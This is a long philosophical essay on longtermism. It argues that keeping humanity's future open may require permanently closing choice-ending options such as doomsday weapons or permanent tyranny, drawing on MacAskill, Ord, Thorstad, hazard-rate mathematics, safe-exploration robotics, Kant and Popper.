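# Why preserving future choice requires permanently closing some options

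## Keeping the future open, and the paradox of closing options to do it

Philosophers who write about humanity's long-term future often argue that people today should keep many futures open, because nobody yet knows which would be good. These philosophers usually also want to close a few options permanently, so that nobody can build a device that could end civilization or seize power so firmly that later generations could never take it back. Each ban takes a choice away from later generations, who might prefer to decide for themselves. The argument for the bans is that later generations could have far fewer choices without them.

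This discussion takes place mostly within longtermism, a school of moral thought that gives great weight to how present decisions affect the very distant future. Its best-known statement comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, who now works at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The underlying worry is older than longtermism and resembles Karl Popper's paradox of tolerance, the puzzle of whether a tolerant society must refuse to tolerate the intolerant.

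### The vocabulary, with a wood as the example

Suppose a village owns a wood. An *option* is a course of action that someone, or humanity as a whole, could still take, such as felling the oaks for timber this winter. *Retained choice* is the range of futures that people can still bring about by later decisions. For the village, this includes everything residents might yet do with the wood, even things nobody has thought of. *Foreclosure* means making an option unavailable, for a time or for good. A by-law against felling would foreclose the timber sale, but felling the oaks would also prevent anyone from walking under four-hundred-year-old oaks there for another four hundred years.

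A *choice-ending option* is one that, once taken, leaves later people with almost no futures to choose between. In the wood, that would be a bonfire in a dry August. A ban on summer fires is therefore a *protective foreclosure*, the foreclosure of a choice-ending option in order to keep other futures available. (A burnt wood does grow back eventually, and there the likeness to human extinction stops.)

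*Lock-in* is a state in which values, institutions or rulers are extremely hard to change for a very long time. Suppose the village hands its wood to a trust, one family appoints all the trustees, and only the trustees may amend the deed. The villagers no longer have a say in what happens to the wood, even though every tree is still standing.

Foreclosures also differ in how long they last and who can undo them. A temporary foreclosure has an end date, like a fire ban that lapses on the first of October. A permanent foreclosure has no end date, though a later village meeting may be able to lift it. Later people cannot lift an irrevocable foreclosure, even if they all want to. People who speak of closing an option "forever" often fail to distinguish permanent from irrevocable foreclosures.

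MacAskill is mainly concerned with values. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he defines value lock-in as an event that makes one value system, or one set of them, persist for an extremely long time. Reason's review of the book, *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, lists his candidates for such an event: a world government, a dominant artificial general intelligence that follows fixed rules, and perhaps early space settlement, where the first settlers' laws could determine who gets access to everything else.

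His historical example is China, where Confucians, Legalists, Mohists and others competed for influence during the Hundred Schools of Thought. As the video channel A Happier World retells it, the Legalist-influenced Qin conquered the country in 221 BC and tried to lock in their ideology by violently suppressing the rival schools, but the dynasty fell fifteen years later. Confucianism then became the favoured doctrine of Chinese dynasties until 1912, a lock-in that lasted some two thousand years but eventually ended.

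MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which people can still shape now but which may later set. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that MacAskill's book offers no measure of how malleable the present is. He has a point, but the argument for keeping options open requires only some chance that history will later become hard to change, even if the present is not unusually malleable.

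### Why people who are unsure want options open

The argument for keeping the future open starts from past moral errors. Earlier generations were confident they knew what a good society looked like, and their descendants find many of those societies appalling. If people today are probably making equally serious mistakes, then locking in today's values would make those mistakes permanent.

Waiting to make a permanent choice can improve the odds of choosing well. Suppose humanity could commit itself now to one of two futures, only one of which is good, and today's best guess has a 50 percent chance of being right. If another century of argument would raise that chance to 80 percent (the numbers are invented), waiting would improve the odds by 30 percentage points, which must be weighed against any harm from the delay. The gain depends on both futures still being available when the century is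 over.

The philosopher Toby Ord made that condition part of a plan in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's long-term potential. Humanity would first reach what he calls existential security, where that potential is no longer in danger. It would then have "room to breathe", in the words of the passage that opens the essay *For A Deep Reflection*, and could take its time deciding which future it wants. Ord calls this period the long reflection. MacAskill uses the term for a stable state of the world, safe from calamity, in which people debate what the good life is and work out what the most flourishing society would be.

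The economist Robin Hanson's *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) collects proposals for the length of the long reflection, which range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to a remark by MacAskill that it might take a million years. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection*, Hanson and another critic, Felix Stocker, object that reducing the risks already requires decisions that the reflection was supposed to postpone.

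MacAskill has since moved to a broader idea. In *Viatopia*, an essay published by Forethought in January 2026, he defines a viatopia as a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody can yet describe that future. The long reflection is one proposal for what a viatopia could be. He compares it to the position of people who can recognise a good next step without knowing their destination, such as a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open, or lost adventurers who climb to higher ground to see the terrain.

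MacAskill contrasts the idea with two rivals. Utopianism means picking an ideal end state and aiming at it, and he thinks its record is bad enough to rule it out. Protopianism, which Popper called piecemeal engineering, means solving the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill likes much about this approach, but he doubts that it offers a way to rank many huge problems that arrive together. He expects that to happen with the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain.

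Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the annotated version of the essay, defines a viatopia more strictly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society with a 60 percent chance of such an outcome and a 40 percent chance of an outcome worth nothing would qualify. So would a society that had already settled, more or less irreversibly, on an excellent course. The definition does not mention open options, which are a means to a good outcome and are useful for as long as people cannot tell which course is excellent. MacAskill adds in a note that the reflection might take little calendar time, given how much thinking superintelligence could do.

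### The closures already inside these plans

In a list he calls provisional, MacAskill suggests that a viatopia might include preserving optionality, so that a wide variety of futures stays possible. The list also includes enough stability that people cannot easily overturn the viatopian structures themselves.

These two items are in tension. A society might choose to dismantle its viatopian arrangements, and the more stable those arrangements are, the harder that is to do. The word "easily" reduces the tension, since an arrangement can be very hard to overturn without being impossible to overturn. But the stability item still requires entrenchment, which means making a rule or a ruler harder to change than ordinary ones, and this reduces the options that the list is meant to preserve.

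MacAskill's long reflection, described in *What We Owe the Future*, includes more closures of this sort. Humanity would delay spreading across the stars. Societies would discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in political office. No culture could become strong enough to conquer the others economically or militarily. He suggests that preventing this might require international rules against any one country growing too populous.

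*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* points out that the population rule conflicts with MacAskill's support for fairly free migration. He wants people to be able to move between societies partly because their moves give some evidence about which societies are better to live in. A country at its population limit would have to turn migrants away, so the evidence would stop where it was most informative. The essay's example of the United States halting all immigration relies heavily on a rule that MacAskill only suggests as a possibility. The two proposals still conflict, though, because a limit meant to protect variety among societies would remove one of the ways people learn from it.

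Even very permissive schemes must close some options. MacAskill mentions Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", a framework in which many communities pursue their own visions of the good society and anyone may leave. Its one prohibition is that no community may impose its vision on the rest. Without it, the framework lasts only until some community becomes strong enough to end it.

### MacAskill's lock-in paradox

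In chapter 4 of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that people need to lock in "some institutions and ideas" to prevent "a more thorough-going lock-in of values", a problem he calls "the lock-in paradox". Hanson quotes the passage in his 2022 review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. MacAskill's reason is that under an entirely laissez-faire approach, cultural evolution would determine how the future goes, and the ideologies that produce the most military power and try to eliminate their competitors would suppress all the others. The paradox holds only if that prediction is roughly right, because nobody would need to lock in anything if the future stayed open without protection.

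Ord had discussed the same problem in *The Precipice*. He observed that someone who wants to minimise lock-in might conclude that the only thing to lock in is a commitment to minimising it. He leaned towards softer commitments that later people could overturn, but only with great difficulty.

Elsewhere in his book, MacAskill writes that if lock-in is going to happen anyway, people should push for open-minded values over parochial ones, but that it would be better to remove the risk of value lock-in altogether. Everyone could then be sure that no rival would get to fix the future, so nobody would have a reason to race for control, skimp on precautions or use force to stay ahead. Keeping the future open in this way requires closing an option, because a government will believe that permanent control is impossible only if somebody has actually made it unavailable, to that government as well as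 to its rivals.

Schliesser (2023) quotes this passage in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* and asks who authorised it. He argues that MacAskill and his movement are presuming to act as humanity's partial legislator without consent from living or future people. He adds that real moral pluralism must also tolerate closed-minded and morally cautious people, and that MacAskill's "plurality of values" does not clearly make room for them. A scholarly review, *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, argues more gently that openness and flexibility are themselves values, often controversial ones, and that later generations may regret them. The reviewer still judges openness the most prudent way to respect those generations' autonomy.

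The strength of these objections depends on what someone proposes to lock in. A Happier World says that preventing lock-in means locking in values such as reason, reflection and empathy, and calls this a paradox it is happy to accept. Those values affect how people think, so a community that lives by obedience to tradition would have good grounds to object. A ban on one kind of weapon would let the same community go on as before. MacAskill's phrase "institutions and ideas" covers both kinds of lock-in. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, he came closer to the more modest kind. Using the US Constitutional Convention as his model, he suggested locking in a process of deliberation that allows experiment and leaves the outcome open.

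### Two cases to test the argument on

In one case, a group is building a doomsday device, a weapon or organism that could end civilization. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper, describes a hypothetical version in which advanced bioweapons give small terrorist groups the capability to kill everyone on Earth. Using such a weapon would leave no one alive to make further choices, and very few people could impose this on everyone else.

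In the other case, a group takes power permanently. This ends choice less obviously, because people survive. *Beyond Existential Risk* nevertheless counts a stable global totalitarian regime from which the world never escapes as an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. It also notes that life under a permanent dictator could have any value from the best possible to the worst, depending on what the dictator wants. Many futures remain physically possible, but one person chooses among them. MacAskill told Wiblin that he expects that person to choose badly, because the processes that bring people to total power usually select for bad traits, and dictators have less reason to reflect on their values when nobody challenges them. Unlike extinction, this outcome leaves some chance that the dictator will step down or have a change of heart.

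Preventing the doomsday device can also make the permanent regime more likely. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a thought experiment in which governments facing a bioweapons threat can form a strong world government. Doing so would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 percent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, lowering the value of civilization at all future times by 5 percent.

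If a future in which humanity survives without the world government has value V, refusing the government gives an expected value of 0.99V. Accepting it gives 0.95V, because survival is certain but everything afterwards is worth 5 percent less. Accepting is therefore worse by 0.04V, though it would be better if the risk it removed were above 5 percent. These figures are assumed, and nobody knows how to measure a 5 percent loss in the value of civilization. But the example shows that a foreclosure can completely remove an option that would end future choice and still leave the future worse than the danger did.

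Two questions remain. Is someone who wants to keep the future open really committed to closing off the doomsday device and the permanent seizure of power? If so, what distinguishes a closure that protects later people's choices from one that makes those choices for them?

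## Why a future left unprotected does not stay open

Refusing to forbid anything in order to keep the future open may leave people with hardly any options a thousand years later. Every ban removes an option, so this policy leaves people with the most options on any given day, but one of those options could be an irreversible choice that eliminates most of the others.

The argument for permanently closing some options has three premises. First, some states of the world are inescapable. Second, somebody can bring one about. Third, if the yearly chance of this stays constant, however small, it is almost certain to happen given enough time. If all three are true, keeping every option open today does not keep the most options open over time, so people who care about later choices have a reason to give up some of their present ones.

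An *absorbing state* is one that a system can never leave. The term comes from Markov chains, which model systems that move between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. One state is *reachable* from another if some sequence of moves leads there. If every state is reachable from every other, people can eventually undo any wrong turn, but a single reachable absorbing state removes that guarantee.

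### One trap among four futures

Suppose a society can move from its present state into any of three futures, and can come back from each and try another. It can also move into a fourth future, ruin, from which it can't return. Banning ruin initially reduces the number of futures the society can reach from four to three.

Suppose also that without the ban there is a 1 percent chance each year that somebody causes ruin. The chance of avoiding ruin for a century is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent, and a society that avoids it can still reach all four futures. In the other 63 percent of cases, ruin is the only future left. The expected number of futures after 100 years is therefore 0.37 × 4 + 0.63 × 1, or about 2.1, compared with 3 under the ban.

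| Years from now | Chance of having avoided ruin | Expected futures, ruin permitted | Futures, ruin foreclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.0 | 3 |
| 20 | 82% | 3.5 | 3 |
| 40 | 67% | 3.0 | 3 |
| 100 | 37% | 2.1 | 3 |
| 300 | 5% | 1.1 | 3 |

Banning ruin raises this count of options only after about 40 years, so a planner who wanted to maximise it over a thirty-year horizon would leave ruin available. A planner who cared about the average over the whole period would have to look almost 90 years ahead before preferring the ban, because permitting ruin provides an extra option in the early years.

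The time it takes for a ban to preserve more choice than it removes depends heavily on the assumptions. With a hundred recoverable futures instead of three, it takes one year, because far more futures are at risk. With three recoverable futures and a yearly chance of 0.01 percent, it takes about 4,050 years. Real bans also tend to close more than their target, as when a ban on work with a deadly pathogen stops some vaccine research. If the ban in the original example also removed one of the three recoverable futures, it would take about 109 years.

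The 40-year delay arises only because ruin counts as an option worth as much as any other. If ruin is left off the list of options, the ban removes nothing from the list and helps from the first year. So even this simple count depends on a judgment about which options are worth having.

### Small chances that do not go away

The example assumes the same risk every year. To allow for a risk that changes, statisticians use the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If h(s) is the hazard rate at time s, the probability of having avoided the event until time t is

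S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds).

The integral adds up the hazard between now and t. The probability of survival depends only on that total, so a short period of high risk can lower it as much as a long period of low risk.

If ten actors could each cause ruin, and each independently has a 0.01 percent chance of doing so in any year, the total hazard is 0.1 percent a year. After 1,000 years the cumulative hazard is 1 and the chance of survival is about 37 percent. After 10,000 years the cumulative hazard is 10 and the chance of survival is about 0.005 percent. With only one such actor, the chances would be 90 percent and 37 percent. Each additional actor adds to the risk because any one of them can ruin everybody, and what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse makes this problem worse.

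A ban that permanently cuts the total hazard to a tenth only makes the chance of survival fall ten times more slowly. It reaches 37 percent after 10,000 years instead of 1,000, and still goes to zero.

The picture changes if the hazard keeps falling. Suppose the ten actors' total hazard of 0.1 percent a year declines smoothly and halves every century. The integral then never exceeds about 0.144, no matter how far ahead one looks, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 87 percent. (If the hazard stays flat within each century and drops by half at the end of it, the figure is about 82 percent.)

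Ord's idea of existential security is a condition on this integral. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects the passages on it from *The Precipice*. Ord asks humanity to bring this century's risk very low and then keep reducing it, though not to zero, which he considers impossible. He compares the total risk to a budget that people must spread over their entire future. With a constant risk of 1 percent a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5 percent of the time it has survived so far. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, from 1 percent to 0.9 percent to 0.81 percent and so on, humanity would have a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

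The post adds, correctly, that a constant risk can be low enough for existential security if the future is finite, though the risk has to be extremely small. If the last stars die in a trillion years, a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year would add up to only about 1 percent. Either way, existential security means a small total risk over the whole future, so a low risk this century is not enough.

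### The same formula describes a permanent tyranny

The formula applies whether the state that lasts is good or bad. S(t) can be the chance that a free society has so far avoided ruin, or that a dictator has stayed in power. MacAskill uses it in the second way in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay arguing that events this century could shape the very distant future in predictable ways. A footnote in Forethought's collected edition of the series considers a society whose chance of leaving its current state falls over time. If the integral stays finite, the society has a positive probability of staying as it is for ever. MacAskill notes that this requires the hazard to fall faster than 1/t.

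The footnote supports an idea he calls lock-in escape velocity. Suppose the leaders of a world government can entrench themselves for only ten years. They use those ten years to make a further twenty very likely, then use the twenty to make a further forty very likely, and so on until their hold on power is indefinite.

Doubling the terms is not quite enough for that. If the leaders have a 95 percent chance of lasting through each term, their chance of surviving ten terms, or 10,230 years, is about 60 percent. It goes on shrinking towards zero after that, because each new term multiplies it by 0.95. This is the borderline case in which the hazard falls roughly as 1/t. To have a real chance of ruling for ever, they also need each term to be safer than the last. If their chance of losing power starts at 5 percent and halves with every term, they never lose it with a probability of about 90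 percent. (For people living under the government, ten thousand years would be bad enough.)

A free society that has reached existential security and a tyrant who has reached escape velocity therefore satisfy the same mathematical condition. Persistence alone does not make an outcome good. A good outcome differs from a bad one in how many futures people can still choose between while it lasts.

MacAskill mentions that one could model lock-in as an absorbing state, meaning a state that can't be left once entered. But he is reluctant to define it that way, because some of the cases he worries about most involve rulers who could change course but never will. He prefers the definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of civilization becomes locked in when uncertainty about its long-run future falls sharply. A completely successful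 ban on civilization-ending weapons would also meet that definition.

### The same problem in robots, cars and sea levels

Engineers who build learning robots face a small version of this problem. They often use a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with added choices that affect where the robot goes next. A robot that doesn't know its surroundings has to explore them, and the usual algorithms reward it for visiting unfamiliar states. Their guarantees assume that the robot can always get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives a model helicopter as a counterexample, since it cannot get back into the air by itself after a crash.

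They propose restricting the robot to plans from which it can return. They call a plan δ-safe if, whenever somebody recalls the robot, it can act in a way that brings it home with probability at least δ, a threshold the designer chooses. This is a small example of protective foreclosure, since the restriction rules out every plan that gives the robot too low a chance of returning.

The restriction can increase what the robot sees. Moldovan and Abbeel tested their method on problems that included exploring Martian terrain, and it explored better than the classical methods. They explain that safe exploration is much more efficient than ordinary exploration when an environment contains states from which the robot cannot return. Ordinary methods start with more options but lose them when the robot enters one of these states.

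Two of their findings complicate any attempt to protect the future with a short list of forbidden acts. First, a list of dangerous states or actions may not be enough. In their example, two plans begin with the same move, after which one stays safe at a level of 0.8 and the other ends in a sink with certainty, so nobody can label the opening move safe or unsafe without knowing what follows. Second, knowing that a way back exists is different from knowing the way. Their robot can enter a state from which one of two routes leads home, with even odds on which, and they count that step as unsafe even though a return route certainly exists. A society that says it can always reverse a policy later may likewise know that a way back exists without knowing how to take it.

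They also prove that deciding whether any δ-safe plan exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. Their algorithm therefore applies a stricter test that is efficient to compute but rejects some safe plans. The algorithm first works out the best way home from every state, then picks the most informative plan that keeps a guaranteed chance of return above δ. A later paper, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), takes a similarly cautious approach with a rover on an unknown map. The rover starts from a few places known to be safe and extends that set step by step.

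The comparison with humanity has limits, because the robot has a home to return to and a designer who set the safety level from outside. A safety level that sounds high for one trip may also be low for many, since a robot with a 99 percent chance of returning from each trip has only a 37 percent chance of returning from a hundred in a row.

Jean-Pierre Aubin, a French mathematician, developed a more general treatment in *Viability Theory* (1991). He starts with a set of acceptable states and a system that people can steer within limits. The *viability kernel* is the set of starting points from which at least one way of steering keeps the system acceptable for ever. A system can be in an acceptable state but already outside the kernel. For example, a car heading for a cliff on a narrow road at 40 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 100 metres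 to stop. At 60 metres from the edge, the car is undamaged and all its controls work, but the driver can no longer keep it from going over.

For a dangerous technology, the equivalent of those 60 metres might be the day the instructions become public, long before anybody uses them. A ban on use passed after that day may be too late. But in Aubin's theory, people deep inside the kernel can steer more or less as they like for now, and they have to avoid particular moves only near its boundary.

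*Lost options commitment* (Martínez Montero, Brede and colleagues, 2023) proposes a metric for how many ways of meeting a climate target later generations would still have after decades of a given policy. Its example target is to keep sea-level rise below 3 metres for 2,000 years. The study combines three speeds of decarbonisation, three levels of carbon dioxide removal and five programmes for reflecting sunlight into 45 long-term strategies. It runs each one through a simplified climate model from various starting points and counts how many miss the target.

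If the world follows a very high emissions path until 2050, more than half of the strategies fail. A moderate path until 2050 leaves most of them available, but all the remaining strategies involve carbon removal or a long programme of reflecting sunlight. Later generations could still meet the target, but no longer by cutting emissions alone.

On the low emissions path, which includes carbon removal from about 2075, the count rises again, and by 2090 all 45 strategies are available. Martínez Montero and colleagues are therefore mostly measuring losses that people can reverse at a price, which are milder than entering an absorbing state.

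The time horizon matters here, as it did in the example with four futures. Martínez Montero and colleagues tried horizons from 500 to 4,000 years and found more lost options with longer ones, because the sea rises slowly and a strategy can appear to work for centuries before it fails. The results stabilised beyond about 2,500 years. Their metric also has a weakness common to any count of options. Once a society has finished decarbonising, the three speeds of decarbonisation are the same strategy, but the metric still counts them separately. Someone could therefore make a policy look more open by splitting one option into several.

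### How well the premises hold

Extinction is surely an absorbing state for human choices, since people who don't exist can't make any. It is less clear whether it would end all civilization. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilization at more than 50 percent, provided most other mammals survive. Even if all life on Earth died, he thinks it about 50 percent likely that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos. If so, he suggests, preventing human extinction might be worth, for example, 75 percent less than people usually suppose. These estimates affect how much would be lost if humanity disappeared, but they are guesses about events nobody has observed.

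Tyrannies are harder to classify, because any that has ended was by definition not absorbing. According to Forethought's essay, this record may be a poor guide because rulers have always died and could never fully determine what their successors would value. MacAskill expects that technology could remove both limits, through digital minds that do not age and new beings designed with chosen preferences.

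The argument does not need a state that lasts forever. Suppose people have a 1 percent chance each year of falling into tyranny and, once under it, a yearly chance q of escaping. In the long run they spend a fraction 0.01/(0.01 + q) of their time under tyranny. If tyrannies last 15 years on average, as the Qin dynasty did, that fraction is about 13 percent. If they last 2,000 years, roughly as long as the Confucian lock-in, it is about 95 percent. The first premise can therefore be weakened a good deal, as long as escape remains much rarer than entry.

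The premise that ruin is nearly certain is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows the hazard rate. Suppose there is an even chance that the true hazard is zero and an even chance that it is 0.2 percent a year. The average is 0.1 percent, which by the earlier calculation gives a 0.005 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years. But the actual chance of survival is about 50 percent, because there is an even chance that no hazard exists. Moldovan and Abbeel show a related problem for robots, where a plan can be safe under the average of several possible worlds but unsafe under the actual mixture. When the risk is uncertain, the justified claim is therefore that ruin becomes nearly certain if a constant hazard exists. That is still a strong reason to act, though weaker than the formula alone implies.

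Risk might also fall without any prohibition. Ord expects that work done now on institutions and on understanding the dangers will reduce risk in many later centuries. He adds that the number of new technological risks may be limited, and if they eventually stop appearing, overall risk would decline partly by itself.

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner worked out a more detailed mechanism in 2020, and *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) examines it. Society divides its labour between producing consumption goods, C, and producing safety, H. The risk at time t is δₜ = δ·Cₜ^ε·Hₜ^(−β), so it rises with consumption and falls with safety, at rates set by the constants ε and β. As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and survival is worth more, so they move labour into safety. Under certain conditions the risk rises for a time and then falls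 exponentially towards zero, leaving a nontrivial chance of surviving for billions of years. A commenter on the paper's Effective Altruism Forum version thought the result depends mainly on safety research reducing risk exponentially and fast enough.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, calls this probably the best argument that risk will fall, but he still doubts it. Technological progress, far more than consumption, makes rogue AI and engineered pathogens more dangerous. Safety technology can also be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. And the model assumes that society spends optimally on safety, although every country would like the others to pay.

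Ord also doubts that settling other planets would make humanity safe. Settlement protects against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but he puts all natural risk over the next century at about 1 in 10,000, compared with a total existential risk of 1 in 6. Most of the risk in his estimates comes from things people might do to one another.

Risk could still fall without bans. Defensive technologies might reduce it greatly, and Thorstad's objections, which concern particular arguments, don't rule this out. But nobody has shown that risk will fall by itself, and until it does, the continuing hazard adds to the cumulative risk.

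### What one closure is worth when other dangers remain

Thorstad's own models raise a different difficulty for protective foreclosure. Suppose each century of human life has value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is 4v if the risk is 20 percent a century and 999v if it is 0.1 percent.

If people eliminate all risk for one century and the old risk then returns, they gain exactly v, the value of one extra century, however dangerous the world was to begin with. Eliminating the risk for N centuries gains N times v. Cutting a 20 percent risk by nine-tenths in every century to come would gain 45v, which is a lot but far from astronomical. The value grows without limit only as the remaining risk approaches zero.

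Thorstad concludes that pessimists about existential risk have a weaker case than they think for making its reduction the top priority. Vanderbilt University used this point as the headline of a 2023 article, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it*. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the same kind of model to more varied patterns of risk and to efforts whose effects last for different lengths of time.

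If the four-futures example included a second kind of ruin, also with a 1 percent chance a year, banning only one of the two would raise the chance of getting through a century from about 13 percent to 37 percent. That gain is well worth having, but the society would still end in ruin eventually. The value of the delay depends on the kinds of ruin that remain possible.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) shows how much a continuing risk of extinction can reduce the value of preventing one catastrophe. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated, in one of their models, that spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1 percent would cost between $18 and $50 for each year of life saved. Thorstad calculates that the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 if humanity also faces an overall extinction risk of 20 percent a century, because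 many of the future people saved from the pathogen would never be born anyway.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to close only two or three options and leave everything else alone. If the dangers are few, a short list of bans could bring the total hazard close to zero. If there are many, a short list achieves little in the very long run, and a long one begins to resemble the control over the future that the bans were supposed to prevent. The case for a small set of bans is strongest if humanity faces only a few serious dangers, and whether it does is an empirical question that the mathematics cannot settle.

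Thorstad grants that reducing risk now could be enormously valuable if the danger is temporary, an assumption he calls the time of perils hypothesis. In his figures, the risk is 20 percent a century during the perilous period and 0.01 percent a century afterward. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 160v if the period lasts two centuries, but only 3v if it lasts twenty and 0.1v if it lasts fifty.

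He takes the phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined other civilizations getting through such a period because they "place limits on what may and what must not be done". On that reading, permanently closing an option removes one trap and is also part of what would have to make civilization safe. Another proposal, which Thorstad sets aside in a footnote, is to put civilization under a single entity able to manage all the risks, perhaps with the help of AI. The danger is that whoever enforces the safety could take over.

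Whatever causes risk to fall, people have to keep it low. Thorstad calculates that for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk must stay below about two in a million per century. If the target is an average of one in a million per century and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it. Each would bear the full burden of its restraint but receive only a tiny part of the benefit, and none could punish later generations for giving up. A ban with no end date has the same problem, because later generations must enforce it and any of them can stop.

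## Limiting freedom for the sake of freedom

A ban that gives later people more futures to choose from can still wrong the people who lose an option now. Hazard rates cannot settle whether anyone is entitled to impose such a ban. Political philosophers have argued about that question for centuries, mostly over dangers smaller than extinction, such as bullying, religious intolerance and people selling themselves into slavery. Immanuel Kant, John Stuart Mill, Karl Popper and John Rawls all defended some limit on freedom by appeal to freedom itself, but they valued freedom for different reasons, so their arguments support different bans.

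### Force used against force

Kant gave his argument in the "Doctrine of Right", the first part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). Guyer (2024), in *The Moral Foundation of Right*, explains what Kant meant by right. People live on a finite surface and cannot avoid one another, and right is the condition in which each is as free to set his own ends as is consistent with the same freedom for everyone else. An action is wrong if it could not coexist with everybody's freedom under a law that applied to all. Kant then argues as follows:

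1. Whatever resists an obstacle to something helps to bring that thing about.
2. A wrongful action is an obstacle to freedom under universal laws.
3. Coercion that resists a wrongful action therefore hinders a hindrance to freedom.
4. Such coercion is consistent with everyone's freedom, so it is right.

Suppose a man locks his neighbour in a cellar, and a passer-by breaks down the door and pins the captor to the wall while the neighbour escapes. The captor loses only the freedom to imprison people, which no law could give to everyone at once. Kant concludes that having a right is the same as having the authority to compel others to respect it.

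One objection is that the argument sets no limit on how much force may be used. Burning down the man's house, for example, might also free the neighbour. Kant answers that the coercion must itself fit a law of reciprocal coercion that binds everyone, including the rescuer. He compares this law to the equality of action and reaction in physics. The comparison suggests that force should be proportionate but gives no way to measure proportion.

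The case for permanently closing an option to protect freedom depends on when a hindrance to freedom begins. Kant says that someone who wishes to violate my freedom does me no wrong as long as he does not act on the wish. A group that has assembled a doomsday weapon without using it has arguably hindered nobody yet, but if everyone waits until the group uses it, nobody will be left to resist.

Kant gives a partial reply in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argues that a neighbour who lives under no common law with me wrongs me by that fact alone, because I have no assurance that I am safe from him. I may require him to join me under a shared law or to move away. By the same reasoning, keeping a doomsday weapon outside any legal control is already a wrong. But many ordinary things also make neighbours feel insecure, and Kant's reply needs some way to exclude them.

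His argument also supports some ways of closing off options better than others. Coercion can mean physically preventing an act or threatening to punish it, and on one reading the passage about hindrances concerns only physical prevention. The threat of punishment is a weak defence against a weapon that would kill the people who impose the punishment, so a ban on such weapons has to rely mainly on keeping people from getting them.

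### Freedoms that permit their own destruction

Popper described three cases of self-defeating freedom in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, which also circulates separately as *Karl Popper on the Paradoxes of Tolerance and Democracy* (1945). They share a structure:

1. Someone demands that a certain freedom have no limits.
2. A freedom without limits includes the freedom to abolish it.
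3. Somebody may use it in that way.
4. The demand therefore fails to protect the freedom it was meant to protect.

The paradox of freedom is that the absence of all restraint leaves the bully free to enslave the meek. The paradox of tolerance is that people who tolerate even the intolerant may be destroyed by them. The paradox of democracy, which *Popper's Paradox of Democracy* (2012) describes as lesser known, is that a majority may decide that a tyrant should rule.

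Popper writes that unlimited tolerance *must* lead to the disappearance of tolerance, but the four steps show only that it *can*. To show that it must, he would also need to assume that groups able and willing to destroy a tolerant society keep appearing, which is again the assumption of a constant hazard.

He is much more cautious about what a tolerant society should do. He thinks suppressing intolerant philosophies would be "most unwise" as long as people can counter them with rational argument and public opinion keeps them in check. But he thinks a society should still claim the right to use force if necessary, because some movements forbid their followers to listen to argument and teach them to answer it with fists or pistols.

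The popular version of the paradox usually omits this condition. *On the Paradox of Tolerance*, an essay from Libertarianism.org, complains that people reduce it to a rule of tolerating everything except intolerance, which Popper never believed. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, goes further and argues that Popper did not advocate censorship. That is hard to reconcile with the end of the same passage, where Popper wants the law to treat incitement to intolerance as a crime, like incitement to murder. Perhaps he saw incitement as the first step of an attack rather than the expression of an opinion, but he doesn't explain how to tell the two apart.

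Somebody also has to decide which movements are intolerant, and a government could apply the label to its opponents. Popper's reply is that the government must itself be accountable to the public, through some form of majority vote and institutions that keep voters well informed. He calls these the best means of control available and adds that no infallible means exist. They work only if voters can still remove a government that abuses its power to suppress. (Constitutions that ban anti-democratic parties, or place some clauses beyond amendment, raise the same difficulty.)

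Popper thought people could easily avoid all three paradoxes by demanding a government that protects citizens equally, tolerates everyone who is prepared to reciprocate, and answers to the public. That demand already includes limits, so enforcing them doesn't contradict it.

MacAskill's lock-in paradox has the same solution. Someone who wants people to keep the ability to choose and to correct their mistakes can rule out a permanent dictatorship without contradiction. Even with the aim restated this way, the ban still has a downside, because it stops a majority from getting a permanent dictator they sincerely want.

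### How dangerous the intolerant must be

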